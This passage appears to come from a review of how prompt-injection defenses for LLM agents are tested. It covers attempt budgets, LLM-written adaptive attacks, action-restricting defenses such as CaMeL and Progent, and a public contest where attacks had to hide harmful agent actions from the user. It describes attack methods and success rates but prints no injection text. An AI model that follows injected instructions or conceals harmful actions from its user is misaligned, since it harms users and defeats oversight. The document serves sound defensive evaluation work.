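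Earlier that year, Schwinn and colleagues had predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test language model defenses, because good attacks take too much time and computation. The study shows that such tests are possible, but it involved three of the best-funded companies in the field. A university group that proposes a defense may not find anyone to attack it as thoroughly.

### The number of attempts

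A defender could still object that no real attacker gets so many tries. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take, but someone running a real service needs to know both.

The success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an adaptive attack on its model Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63.0% suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

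For language models, a cap on the number of attempts limits the attacker much as epsilon, the maximum perturbation size, does for images. Without that number, a claim that the attack success rate is "under 5%" is as vague as "robust to small perturbations" with no stated radius. The number is also meaningful in practice, since a company can limit how many attempts a user makes.

### Benchmarks that write new attacks

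Human attackers are expensive, and no two contests are the same. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make adaptive testing routine by having a language model write the injections. The model starts from existing attacks and gets six rounds to improve, and is told only how often each attempt succeeded. They ran this procedure against ten defenses on five models, using tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, so the same effort went into attacking each defense, though the attacks themselves differed.

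The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 389 AgentDojo tests. "Useful work" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.

| Defense | Useful work | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
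| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard, a detector, blocked the fixed attack in every test, but the adaptive attack succeeded in more than a quarter of them. In some rows of the results, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text instead of reusing the attacks it started from. A real attacker would use whichever worked, so evaluators should count a defense as failing a test if either attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

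The result for Spotlighting shows another weakness of fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured a success rate as low as 1% for AgentDojo's built-in attacks, but one of those attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time here. The model behind the agent probably explains much of the difference. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the same attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense at all, so any defense tested on that model would have looked very effective.

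Adaptive benchmarks have a similar problem, because the score depends on the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, gave several automated attackers equal computing budgets against the model Qwen3.6-35B. Three of them broke 57.3%, 68.2% and 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios. A defender who tested against the first would report a much safer model than one who tested against the last. Hofer and colleagues found that the score also depends on which language model writes the attacks. More capable models wrote better injections, but some with strong safety training refused to write any, and a defender could mistake these refusals for robustness in the model being tested.

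Damianakis and Psounis tested four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model in their study, and none broke more than 6 of 97 scenarios (6.2%). The fixed attack alone broke 4. Either the model really is hard to inject, or all four attackers miss the same weaknesses. Google figures cited in the paper make the second possibility worth taking seriously. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one type of injection. The general attacker could have used that type too, but evidently did not explore it fully.

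Some defenders now run adaptive tests themselves. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to check whether each action follows from the user's request. They report that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. This is better evidence than a score against fixed strings, but the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had also passed their own designers' adaptive tests.

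He and colleagues also compared older defenses under fixed and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

### Defenses that control what the agent may do

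The defenses that held up best under AutoDojo restrict the agent's actions rather than relying only on recognising malicious text. Progent checks each action against permissions drawn up from the user's request. In CaMeL, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, while a second reads the untrusted documents but can't take any action. CaMeL then checks the source of each action's details, such as the account number for a payment. ROPE makes a similar check on sensitive details.

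If the rules are right, rewording an injection should not help, because the rules don't depend on how persuasive the text is. CaMeL's results on GPT-5.4-mini fit this, with fixed and adaptive attacks both succeeding 1.8% of the time. Such rules come closer than anything else in this field to the proofs available for some image classifiers, and like those proofs, they make the system less useful. CaMeL cut useful work on GPT-4o-mini from 66.7% to 26.3%. The loss may be much smaller with a stronger model, since CaMeL's developers reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of tasks with the defense and 84% without it.

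Several groups have tested Progent. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security company, attacked it on a small open model. The fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an adaptive attack they wrote by hand succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point, with a weak model and a single attack template. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed them once against three defenses. The injections succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. Those rates are lower bounds, since nobody adapted the injections to the defenses.

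The groups disagree more about usefulness. On GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced useful work by 3.5 points and ROPE by 7.1. Damianakis and Psounis measured losses of 18 to 32 points for the three defenses they tested. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, Progent reduced useful work from 46.7% and 36.7% to less than 7% for the two models Ma and colleagues tested. ROPE did much better there, but four of its designers also helped build AutoDojo, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

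None of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested was of this kind. Nobody has yet attacked one with the same combination of human skill and computing power, so the low rates were measured against weaker attackers than the ones that defeated Spotlighting.

### A contest with success defined in advance

The organisers of a public contest can bring in skilled attackers and define success before the attacks begin. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. For each of 41 scenarios, the organisers specified the user's task, where the attacker could write, the harmful action and the criteria for success. The attacker also had to keep the user from noticing, so the agent's final message could not reveal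 what had happened.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the final message from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and the attack passed only if every score was above 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the model.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The definition left little room for argument about whether an agent had taken the harmful action, because the record of its actions shows whether it took the forbidden step. The part of the definition about concealment, which affected 34 of the 41 scenarios, is easier to dispute. The organisers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. A developer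 could reasonably ask how many successes would remain with a different threshold or a different judge.

Outsiders can't check most of the verdicts either. The organisers released their evaluation software and 95 successful attacks on one open model. They gave the full data only to government institutes in the UK and the US, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. Withholding the rest keeps working attacks away from criminals, but it also stops outsiders from repeating most of the tests. Repeating tests helped settle disputes over image models, because anyone with the altered images and the stored model could do it.

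Defining success also did not settle what the rates mean. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for a verdict, and they made only 67,634 submissions, so the overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% is a rate per attempt, averaged over people of very different skill. Anthropic reported 63.0% for the same model, but that is the chance that a strong automated attacker succeeds at least once in a hundred tries on other tasks. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate until the contest closed, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked.
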